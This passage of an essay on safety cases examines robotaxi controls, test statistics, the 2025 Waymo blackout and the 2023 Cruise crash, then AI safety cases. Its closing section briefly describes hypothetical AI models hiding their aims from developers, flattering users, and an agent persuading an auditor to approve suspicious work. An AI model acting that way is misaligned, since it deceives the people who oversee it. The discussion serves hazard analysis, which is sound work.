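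Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable therefore holds only in a weaker sense, that engineers cannot promise they have found every dangerous interaction. This does not mean that a serious accident is likely or that a particular control is useless. Sagan's and Downer's warnings are more useful for judging a safety case because they identify assumptions that a reviewer can examine.

### Claiming only the net reduction

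A safety case should count the new ways in which a control can cause harm, and claim only what is left of the benefit:

net reduction = harm prevented − harm from the control's own errors − harm from changed behaviour

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 100 injury crashes a year and that a new braking monitor would prevent 40 of them. The monitor also brakes for no reason and causes nine rear-end collisions. Remote operators who trust it react more slowly to other problems, which adds six crashes, so the company can claim a net reduction of 25%, not 40%.

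The company also has to account for uncertainty in the harmful effects. If its data are consistent with anywhere from three to 40 rear-end collisions, the net result could be anywhere from 31 fewer crashes to six more, so the company cannot yet claim any reduction. Better data on unnecessary braking would do more to settle the question than further tests of how often the monitor prevents crashes.

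Engineers can look for these new failure paths by asking what information the control uses, what it would do if that information were wrong, who would correct it, and whether the same fault would make correcting it harder. Asking these questions about MCAS would have shown that it relied on a single sensor, that it would repeatedly push the nose down if the sensor was wrong, and that the pilots would have to correct it while the same fault made that harder.

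Some paths will remain unknown, and nobody can subtract those, but engineers can limit the damage by restricting what the control can do. A monitor that can only slow a car gently will prevent fewer crashes than one that can stop it suddenly in a motorway lane, but it will also do less harm when it is wrong. Boeing instead expanded what MCAS could do during development, extending it to lower speeds and raising the limit on its stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian findings that AirInsight quotes. The NTSB reports that Boeing left the hazard rating at "major" after pilots tried a revised version in a simulator in 2016.

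## Whether risk reduction can be given a number before deployment

To work out whether a control reduces harm overall, a company needs figures for the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. Regulators want these figures before large numbers of the cars are on the road, but engineers disagree about whether anyone can supply them. BMW estimated the injury risk of its traffic-jam system, which drives on motorways at up to 60 km/h, as part of its release process. Engineers who work this way value a control by how much it lowers the estimated risk. Burton and McDermid think that a single accident rate becomes less useful as systems grow more complex, because it rests on assumptions about roads, traffic and software that may not hold.

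### How far a car has to drive

Suppose a car has collisions at random, at an average rate of r per kilometre. Its chance of driving t kilometres without one is e^(−rt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, engineers choose a distance so long that a car with rate r would complete it without a collision only 5% of the time:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Burton calculates that a car would have to drive about 11.6 million km without a collision to show that it meets a target of one collision per 3.85 million km, a figure taken from German crash statistics. A target of one hazardous event per ten million hours would require 30 million hours of driving without such an event, which would take 100 test cars driving ten hours a day about 82 years.

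Deaths are rarer still. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a figure of 275 million miles that a car would have to drive without a death to show that it kills less often than human drivers do. Waymo's cars had driven about that far without a human driver by the end of June 2026, counting all software releases together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) starts from a rate of one death per 250 million km, which would take about 750 million km of testing to demonstrate. If the tolerable rate is 20 times lower, because perception is only one source of risk and automated cars should be safer than human drivers, the distance is 15 billion km.

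The test also rejects many good cars. A car twice as safe as the target has a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. After a collision, the engineers cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because this gives a bad car extra chances to pass by luck, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The engineers could plan from the start to allow one collision, but Burton's car would then have to drive about 18.3 million km.

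Engineers can shorten the test by accepting less confidence. ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level, and according to Betschinske and colleagues, its worked example uses 67%. Raising that level to 99% would more than quadruple the test distance.

### Updates and unfamiliar roads

The result applies only to the software and the mix of roads that the engineers tested. Suppose an update improves the car overall but makes it misread temporary yellow lane markings, which causes one collision per million kilometres. That fault alone produces almost four times the tolerable rate in Burton's example, and driving with the old software could not have revealed it. Burton says engineers have to start again whenever they change the function or its environment.

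Different roads can have the same effect even if the car doesn't change. Suppose a car never crashes in the dry but crashes on average once per million kilometres in the rain. On test routes where 5% of the driving is in rain, it averages one crash per 20 million km and has a 56% chance of completing the 11.6 million km without a crash. In a city where half the driving is in rain, it averages one crash per two million km, nearly twice the tolerable rate.

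Engineers can keep some of the evidence gathered before a change if they have good reason to think the change made nothing worse. If they are 95% confident that the old version met the target, and 90% confident that the new one is at least as safe, they can be at least 85% confident that the new one meets it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops a fuller calculation for a car that moves between settings, such as from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer. It combines the failure-free driving in both settings with the assessor's confidence that the new setting is no more dangerous. That confidence also needs evidence, such as data showing that dangerous situations are less frequent in summer. Such evidence is hard to get for a software update, because a small change to the code can cause a large change in behaviour.

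### Counting more frequent events

Engineers need less data if they count an event that happens more often than collisions. ISO 21448 uses the example of automatic emergency braking, a control that can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason. If a car is close behind in one out of ten false brakings, and its driver cannot stop in one out of five of those, then one false braking in 50 causes a collision. A tolerable rate of one collision per 3.85 million km then corresponds to one false braking per 77,000 km, which engineers can demonstrate in 231,000 km.

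The result depends on the two shares, which are invented here. If cars in a new city follow each other twice as closely, the same rate of false braking may cause twice as many collisions. Betschinske and colleagues add that engineers usually enter such shares as fixed numbers, without allowing for uncertainty.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) splits a target of one collision per 100,000 km into how often objects appear and how often the car fails to detect one. If an object appears every ten kilometres, the car can miss at most one in 10,000, and showing that takes 30,000 objects without a miss. Encountering that many objects on the road would take 300,000 km, as far as testing for collisions directly. Collecting them on a test track or from old recordings reduces the driving needed, but the result then depends on those objects being as hard to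 detect as the ones on the road.

Near misses offer another shortcut. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For a car, engineers record how much time was left before a collision in each close call, fit a curve to the closest calls, and extend it to zero. Beyond a chosen threshold, the share of near misses that are at least y seconds closer is

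(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets how fast the numbers fall and ξ sets the shape of the curve. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The invented figures below, per million kilometres, have the same σ of 0.087 seconds and differ only in ξ.

| Time left before a collision | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.0 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Under 0.8 seconds | 100 | 113 |
| Under 0.6 seconds | 10 | 16 |
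| None (a collision) | 0.01 | 0.11 |

After a million kilometres of driving, an engineer would struggle to tell which column describes the car, even though the predicted collision rate is one per 100 million km in the first column and one per nine million km in the second.

The method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but a car that fails to see a stopped lorry doesn't brake at all, so its record may contain few such near misses before the crash.

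The evidence for the method is mixed. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and others that used far less driving than a failure-free test needs and predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, but the predictions depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted a model to data from Waymo's sensors and tested it on data held back from the fitting. Across six sites, the model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones, so it would probably overestimate the number of crashes too. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes later models of this kind for main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They estimate the crash risk on a road, which could help a company choose where to operate, but they do not isolate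 the effect of a control in the car.

### Starting from a cautious belief

Before testing starts, engineers usually have design analyses, component tests and experience with earlier cars. In Bayesian statistics, they express what they already believe as a "prior" distribution over possible failure rates, then update it with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the updated distribution depends heavily on the prior, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that inventing the details of a full prior risks "dangerously unsound reasoning".

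Conservative Bayesian inference asks the engineers for much less. They might say only that they are 80% confident that the car is at least ten times safer than the target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. In this case, the worst prior puts an 80% probability on a car exactly ten times safer than the target, and 20% on a car that only just misses it. If θ is the initial confidence, the confidence that the car meets the target after t collision-free kilometres is

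θe^(−rt/10) / (θe^(−rt/10) + (1 − θ)e^(−rt))

Setting this to 95% for Burton's target gives these distances:

| Initial confidence that the car is ten times safer than the target | Collision-free distance needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.6 million km |
| 80% | 6.7 million km |
| 90% | 3.2 million km |
| 95% | None |

An engineer who starts with 50% confidence has to drive slightly further than in the ordinary test, while one who starts with 95% confidence doesn't have to drive at all. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. The formula also gives 69 million for someone who is already 90% confident that the car kills one hundredth as often as human drivers.

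The method is conservative about everything except that initial confidence. If the engineers claim 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, then 3.2 million km of road testing supports a confidence of 68% rather than 95%. Betschinske and colleagues know of no standard way to turn expert knowledge or data from earlier cars into a prior, and recommend a neutral prior until a standard way exists. Engineers who use this method in a safety case should therefore justify the initial confidence as carefully as the road tests.

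The method also suits a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with a few cars and uses each period of safe driving to justify the next. The initial confidence then only has to support a short period of driving by those cars.

### BMW's method

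*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW and its partners estimate risk starting from the components. They list dangerous scenarios and build a Bayesian network for each one, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities with a probability distribution for each and arrows showing which depend on which. In one example, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the lane. The network links the stopped vehicle's position and the automated car's speed to the distance at which each sensor detects the vehicle, then to the speed of any collision, and then to the chance of injury. A computer draws 100,000 random combinations of values from the network and averages the injury risk across them.

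A simpler example shows where the saving in test data comes from. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect one. In 1,000 trials, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. BMW adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of trials, so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. The estimated miss rates are then 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the chance that at least two sensors miss is

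p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so the two-out-of-three design cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100.

That factor depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to all three. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 trials would include no such pedestrian, yet the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate. The full network can include shared causes, such as rain that both shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery, but only if somebody has thought of them. The formula also multiplies small mistakes. Another of BMW's examples misprints 1/1002 as 0.0001 and repeats the error for the other two sensors. Using those figures in the formula would make the car look 100 times safer.

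The total covers performance limits in the listed scenarios. BMW handles software bugs separately, through the development rules in ISO 26262, because there is no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. BMW also accepts that it may have overlooked a scenario.

### Switching one control on and off

All these methods estimate the risk of a whole car or one of its functions. To measure what a single control contributes, engineers can run the same scenarios with the control on and off. They can choose dangerous scenarios instead of waiting for crashes to happen by chance, but they must then weight the results by how often each scenario occurs. Suppose a control prevents 90% of crashes with cars that cut in and 10% of crashes with stopped vehicles. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a reduction of 50%. If four out of five such crashes on the road involve stopped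 vehicles, the real reduction is 26%.

BMW's stopped-vehicle example comes close to such a test. The simulation gave about 1,120 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, give or take 216, from this scenario alone. The benchmark for human drivers was 150 from all causes. An analysis of the simulated runs showed that the car's speed mattered most, so the engineers added a control that limits how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane. They chose the limit to bring the risk within the overall budget, but give no figure for the resulting risk. They warn that they made their published numbers somewhat less realistic to keep the examples clear. They recommend comparing a sample of simulated runs with the real vehicle's behaviour, but report no such comparison.

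Terrosi and colleagues measured both sides of the comparison, but only in a simulated city. Their safety monitor prevented 57% of the last network's crashes in normal traffic.

Replaying recorded journeys avoids inventing the traffic, but the recorded drivers cannot react. If the control makes the car brake earlier than it did in the recording, the lorry behind carries on as before, and the engineers need a model of what its driver would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) relies on such models to work out which collisions would have happened if trained operators had not taken over. Its 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but serious collisions were too rare for this. Recordings also become less useful when the company changes the hardware, because a sensor with a different resolution or position would have recorded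 different data.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately create a fault, for example by freezing the camera image, and check whether the control handles it. This measures how often the control works once a fault has occurred, but only for the faults they chose. They need field data to find out how often those faults occur.

The most direct test is to use the control in a random half of the fleet. This needs no simulation, but detecting a 20% reduction in injury crashes with reasonable reliability takes about 640 crashes. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that is about a billion miles of driving. For most individual controls, a company would have to compare near misses or hard braking instead, and then assume that injuries fall in proportion.

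### Criteria for each scenario

Burton and McDermid argue that accident rates alone are not enough, because companies struggle to demonstrate them with sufficient confidence, driving conditions vary too much for results to carry over easily, and both the cars and the roads keep changing. They want the industry to agree on criteria for particular scenarios and to add other measures, including qualitative ones, that engineers can predict during design and observe on the road.

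When a red X closes a motorway lane, a criterion might be that the car leaves the lane in at least 999 closures out of 1,000. A car that does so in all of 3,000 representative closures meets the criterion with 95% confidence, and the engineers can report results for heavy traffic and rain separately. They could add a qualitative argument, such as that somebody compared the car's specification with the rules for motorway signs. That comparison has no failure rate, but it could reveal a hazard that a million simulated journeys without red Xs would miss.

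Such criteria are easier to test and harder to misread than one overall figure. But a car could pass all of them and still be too dangerous if the scenarios it handles least well are also the most common. Deciding how strict each criterion should be therefore requires at least a rough estimate of how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it causes. Rough estimates also help set priorities. In BMW's examples, a tree falling between the car and the one in front accounts for about 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, so the engineers accept that risk and focus on the stopped vehicle.

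Burton and McDermid want numerical targets with stated confidence levels at release, and they describe the British proposal to leave checking the overall accident rate to a regulator who monitors the cars in use. RAND concluded that new test methods might never establish the safety of automated cars with certainty, and called for regulations that can adapt. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing and found none that could replace it completely. An estimate made before release is therefore good enough to compare designs and reject a bad one, but not to prove that a new car meets a target as low as one hazardous event per ten million hours.

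### Comparing predictions with results

Companies could largely settle how far to trust these numbers by publishing their predictions before release and the field results afterwards. BMW says its system is operating within expected norms, but gives no figures. If several companies published 20 predicted upper limits between them, each with 90% confidence, about two of the true rates should exceed their limits. If eight did, the methods would be overconfident, and regulators could demand a larger margin.

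BMW could check some of its assumptions without waiting for injuries. In its example, BMW assumes that a car meets a partly blocked lane once every 50 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each using the system for an hour a day, would meet about 600 a month, which is enough to check the assumed frequency and the typical detection distances. The company could also test its predictions for individual controls, such as how often the speed limit on passing traffic should prevent an emergency stop.

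Good results on those measures would not resolve Burton and McDermid's deeper worry that the model leaves out some dangers. To check for this, investigators could record how many serious incidents fit none of the scenarios the company listed before release. If only one in 50 fell outside the list, the predicted total would be missing little, but if one in three did, the company could have estimated every listed scenario correctly and still have understated the risk by a third.

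## Whether controls that work for one vehicle work for a fleet

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, call the same remote staff and drive on the same streets, so one event can make hundreds of them need the same control at once. This happened to Waymo in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Companies usually test a control on one car at a time and assume it will work equally well in a thousand, which is reasonable if each car gets into trouble separately. A 2023 crash, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, shows the danger of handling simultaneous problems with a rule that every car follows.

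### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits in place until the answer comes.

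Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed replies. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked well in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, that the first signals failed around noon and its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

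The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that a single car can handle a dark signal, but they provide little evidence about delays. If every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been one long stop for every four or five crossings. Waymo does not report the actual rate, which is lower because the count of long stops includes some in ordinary traffic jams.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarised a 2 March 2026 city hearing on the blackout. It reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times and that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The second figure is probably a count of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

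SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three cases in which stopped cars got in the way of the fire department:

- At about 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm came up against a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.
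- A crew on its way to another fire, which started at about 5:30 pm, found a Waymo car blocking Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later. The city had already sent two messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders on a day when they were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. At the March hearing, Waymo also blamed the slow hotline on the surge in remote requests. The hotline was the backup for a car that remote staff had failed to move, so the surge weakened both controls.

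SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from the effect of the power cut. City staff recorded 42 incidents involving automated cars, compared with six the previous Saturday, but they were busy and probably missed many. The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged, so the backlog does not explain everything. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders cannot check its explanation.

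### How a control can pass every test and still fail

A simple example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog builds up. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 12 remote staff. Each car makes one request an hour, and a request takes 30 seconds to answer. The staff can handle

12 × 3,600 / 30 = 1,440 requests an hour

which is comfortably more than the 1,000 they receive. If requests arrive at random, fewer than one in five has to wait, and the average wait is under two seconds. Even with 30% more requests, the average wait is only about 17 seconds.

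If the traffic lights fail and each car sends requests ten times as often, the staff receive 10,000 requests an hour. They can answer 1,440, so about 8,560 go unanswered every hour.

That figure assumes that the cars keep driving and sending requests. If each car stops until it gets an answer, the queue cannot be longer than the fleet, but it still grows until 856 cars are waiting and 144 are moving. At that point, the moving cars make only as many requests as the staff can answer, and each car waits about 36 minutes for an answer. The queue also forms quickly, with about 700 cars stopped within ten minutes.

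Engineers who tested this control by sending one request at a time would get a correct answer in 30 seconds every time, and could truthfully report a success rate of 100%. But they would not have tested what happens when the requests arrive together.

Doubling the staff would not help much, because 712 cars would still be waiting. Keeping up with 10,000 requests an hour would take 84 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. If the cars could cross nine out of ten dark signals without asking, the original 12 people could handle the remaining requests. Reducing the requests is therefore cheaper, provided the cars correctly identify which signals they can cross alone.

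The example leaves out the streets, where a stopped car can block the car behind it. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others during the blackout. Staff may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if their system treats each car's request separately. If they answer requests in the order they arrive, they could waste time on cars that have nowhere to go.

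### What Waymo and the regulators did next

Waymo's main changes address the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert so the company can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Waymo told the March hearing that it had increased training for hotline staff and introduced a way to prioritize urgent problems.

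These are sensible changes, but the first two help only when traffic lights fail. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). In both events, one cause stopped several cars in the same part of the city, though neither event tests the blackout fix.

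Regulators have considered the blackout without making a finding about it. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (August 2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. The commission's staff ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for road safety. They did ask Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions and found its answer "responsive", which means Waymo answered the question but doesn't establish that anyone had tested its procedures.

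San Francisco runs the fire engines and ambulances that Waymo's cars blocked, but has no power over the company's permits. After the July gridlock, its mayor asked the state for standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

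In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's whole fleet from the state's freeways after some of its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

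Waymo's cars blocked streets because they waited for help, but on 2 October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors, moved before anyone could help.

A human-driven car hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped less than two seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it started to pull over to the side of the road. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a rear tyre on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

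The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over usually makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Cruise had programmed its cars to do so after a side impact, and this car wrongly registered one. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two other errors identified by the engineering consultancy Exponent: the car did not detect where the woman was, and it misidentified its own location. Exponent found no hardware or software failure.

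The remote staff were not overloaded. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging her. More staff would not have helped, but a rule that the car stay still until someone had looked at the video would probably have prevented the dragging.

Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have chosen the pull-over rule because people had criticised its cars for blocking streets. The investigators' redacted report does not confirm this. If Koopman is right, a rule meant to fix a problem with the fleet made each car more dangerous after a crash.

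The two events seem to require opposite rules because a fleet blocks far more traffic by waiting at dark signals than by waiting after collisions. In an invented example, a fleet has one collision a day, and the car involved blocks one lane for ten minutes while someone checks for injured people. If 800 cars each wait ten minutes at a dark signal on the same evening, they block junctions for a total of 133 hours. A car should therefore stay still after a possible collision with a person, but leave the junction when it is only unsure about a signal.

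### What Cruise told its regulators

A regulator needs to know what one car did to judge whether the rest of the fleet is safe. Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's disclosures after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. According to the report, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October 2023. Cruise's representatives planned to play a video in the briefings and let it "speak for itself", and they did not mention the dragging to the state and federal regulators. Internet problems probably kept some of those regulators from seeing the whole video.

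Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, also left out the dragging. The DMV did not suspend Cruise's permits until 24 October, so the company's other cars could keep driving in California for three weeks under the same pull-over rule.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report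 Over 2023 Crash*).

The admission should carry more weight than the law firm's finding, because Quinn Emanuel was working for both Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. An argument that relies on learning from accidents therefore needs evidence that the regulator will get the facts, for example that each car automatically sends its crash recordings to the regulator.

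### Claims about the whole fleet

A safety case for a robotaxi service needs claims that no test of a single car can support. The two events suggest at least four:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Remote staff can answer urgent requests in time when one event affects the whole fleet | Load tests that simulate a city-wide emergency, with the real number of staff |
| A car is safe when help comes late or not at all | Trials in which engineers delay the answer or cut the connection, including after a simulated collision |
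| Stopped cars do not trap one another or block a junction | Simulations of the whole fleet, and trials with many cars on closed roads |
| Emergency crews can reach the company and get a car moved quickly | Unannounced calls to the hotline, and joint exercises with the fire department |

For the first claim, the company should report both how many requests its staff could handle and how long cars usually wait. In the queueing example, the average wait stayed under 20 seconds until the staff were close to their limit, so the average would have given little warning.

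The second claim is the hardest to support because the safe action depends on why the car stopped, and the car may be wrong about that, as the Cruise car was. The car therefore needs a rule for when it is unsure. Staying still after any impact is the cautious choice, but it could cause trouble after an earthquake, when many cars might report impacts at once and some would be stopped on evacuation routes.

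A limit on how many cars can be in one district would support the third claim. If no more than 50 cars are near a hospital, no more than 50 can get stuck there, whether the cause is a power cut, a flood or something nobody has thought of. The limit would also make passengers wait longer on ordinary days.

The fourth claim needs tests because a written plan is weak evidence. Before the power cut, Waymo had a hotline and, by its own count, had trained more than 25,000 first responders. SFMTA asks regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them in exercises with local agencies.

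### Which methods could have found these failures

Late commands are one of STPA's standard prompts, so an analyst using the method would ask what happens if a remote worker answers too late. For Cruise, the analyst would ask when pulling over is unsafe, and "when someone is under the car" is a fairly obvious answer. But an analyst who drew one car and one remote worker would find only a single late answer, and might well decide that the car should wait. The analyst would see the queue only by drawing one team serving the whole fleet.

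Engineers who base safety arguments on barriers would have asked whether the event that creates the need for remote help could also delay that help. This is the right question about the blackout, but it seems more obvious now than it would have beforehand, when the records showed fast answers in smaller outages. The engineers' diagrams would have been less useful to Cruise, because they would have shown pulling over as a barrier that limits harm.

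A reviewer looking for defeaters could have written "unless 500 cars ask at once", which is short and easy to test. But writing down a doubt is not enough if the company dismisses it. Koopman reports that after the crash, Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", so they would probably have dismissed it beforehand too.

The framework of technical, management and governance layers includes the prompt "risk transference", which fits firefighters having to move Waymo's cars. Another prompt, about several legal jurisdictions, fits the split between the two state agencies and the city. But these prompts are so broad that they would fit almost any accident in hindsight, and Waymo could not have used them to work out how many staff it needed.

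Monitoring has the best documentary support because an earlier emergency served as a warning. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Monitoring can also lead a company to make the wrong change. The complaints about Cruise before its crash were largely about blocked streets, and a company that responded only to those would have made its cars quicker to pull over.

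Pre-release estimates of crash risk would have missed the blackout problem because they don't include delays to ambulances. The engineers who made those estimates could have predicted the queue in an afternoon if someone had asked them to count requests.

Sceptics can point out that both companies added these features for safety and both features did harm. This supports Sagan's advice to check what else a control does. It gives weaker support to Perrow's view that such accidents are inevitable, because people had foreseen much of the problem. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote staff, and a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency plans in late 2024.

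An earthquake that also knocks out the mobile network would leave the cars with no remote help. This scenario would be a harder test of all these methods, because nobody can look up the answer in an accident report.

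## Whether the argument carries over to general-purpose AI

Every car in a robotaxi fleet does the same job on roads the company has chosen, whereas general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, have no fixed job. Burton and McDermid limited their 2023 proposals to narrow uses of machine learning, and their method depends on that limit because they assess a task partly by how confidently anyone can specify safe behaviour for it. Nobody can write that specification for a system that both drafts contracts and edits a company's software.

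A carmaker can keep its cars off smart motorways, but the developer of a model open to anyone with an account cannot restrict its use in a comparable way. The model's abilities grow with each version, and sometimes between versions as users find better prompts and connect it to better tools. Many organisations build products on the same model and do not control its updates. People also deliberately look for ways round its safeguards, whereas a hazard such as rain on a car's camera is not deliberate. A failure rate measured last month may therefore be wrong today even if the model has not changed.

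### Claims about the whole system

Some safety engineers think the methods still carry over, provided the safety case covers more than the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins, McDermid and colleagues, 2025) proposes an argument for both narrow and general-purpose AI. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety alongside concerns such as privacy), integrated (connecting technical evidence to the social setting) and grounded (keeping established norms such as matching effort to risk). For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes would have to make claims about the model, the software around it and the doctors who read the summaries, so the model's score on a medical exam would be only a small part of the evidence.

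Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case should cover the system's whole life. They object that most safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, rely on tests of the finished model. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and tests such as those for bird strikes are one step among many.

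In the worked example, the top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events sit beneath this goal: the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or it hides its real aims from its developers. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Developers cannot keep all the dangerous information out of the training data, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add further safeguards. A named person then accepts the remaining risk, including side effects of the controls. For example, training a model on human approval can make it tell users what they want to hear.

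This is better than a list of test scores because a reviewer can ask what the developers did at each stage. But the evidence in the diagram comes from published research on various models, so the example shows where evidence would go, not that any particular system is safe.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add ways of arguing when there is no agreed right answer to test against. One is to compare the AI with whatever it would replace. They illustrate their approach with a government system that helps evaluate tenders. A department could claim, for example, that its assessors make serious mistakes no more often with the AI than without it. The department can test this claim, which covers the whole system, but the claim is less reassuring if nobody has checked how good the assessors were. Lee and colleagues also want safety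 cases linked to live measurements, so that an update from the model's supplier prompts a review of the claims it affects.

### STPA on AI agents inside a company

STPA, the method for finding unsafe commands and poor feedback, does not need a full specification of the model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a hypothetical agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and can read sensitive code. Mylius mapped the people, teams and programs that direct the agent or check its work, then asked how each command could lead to the loss of that code.

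In one resulting scenario, staff notice a problem but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants the research finished, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve work the auditor would otherwise have found suspicious. In a third, a command fails because of a software bug, and there is no check that it worked. Testing the model alone would probably not reveal the first or third scenario.

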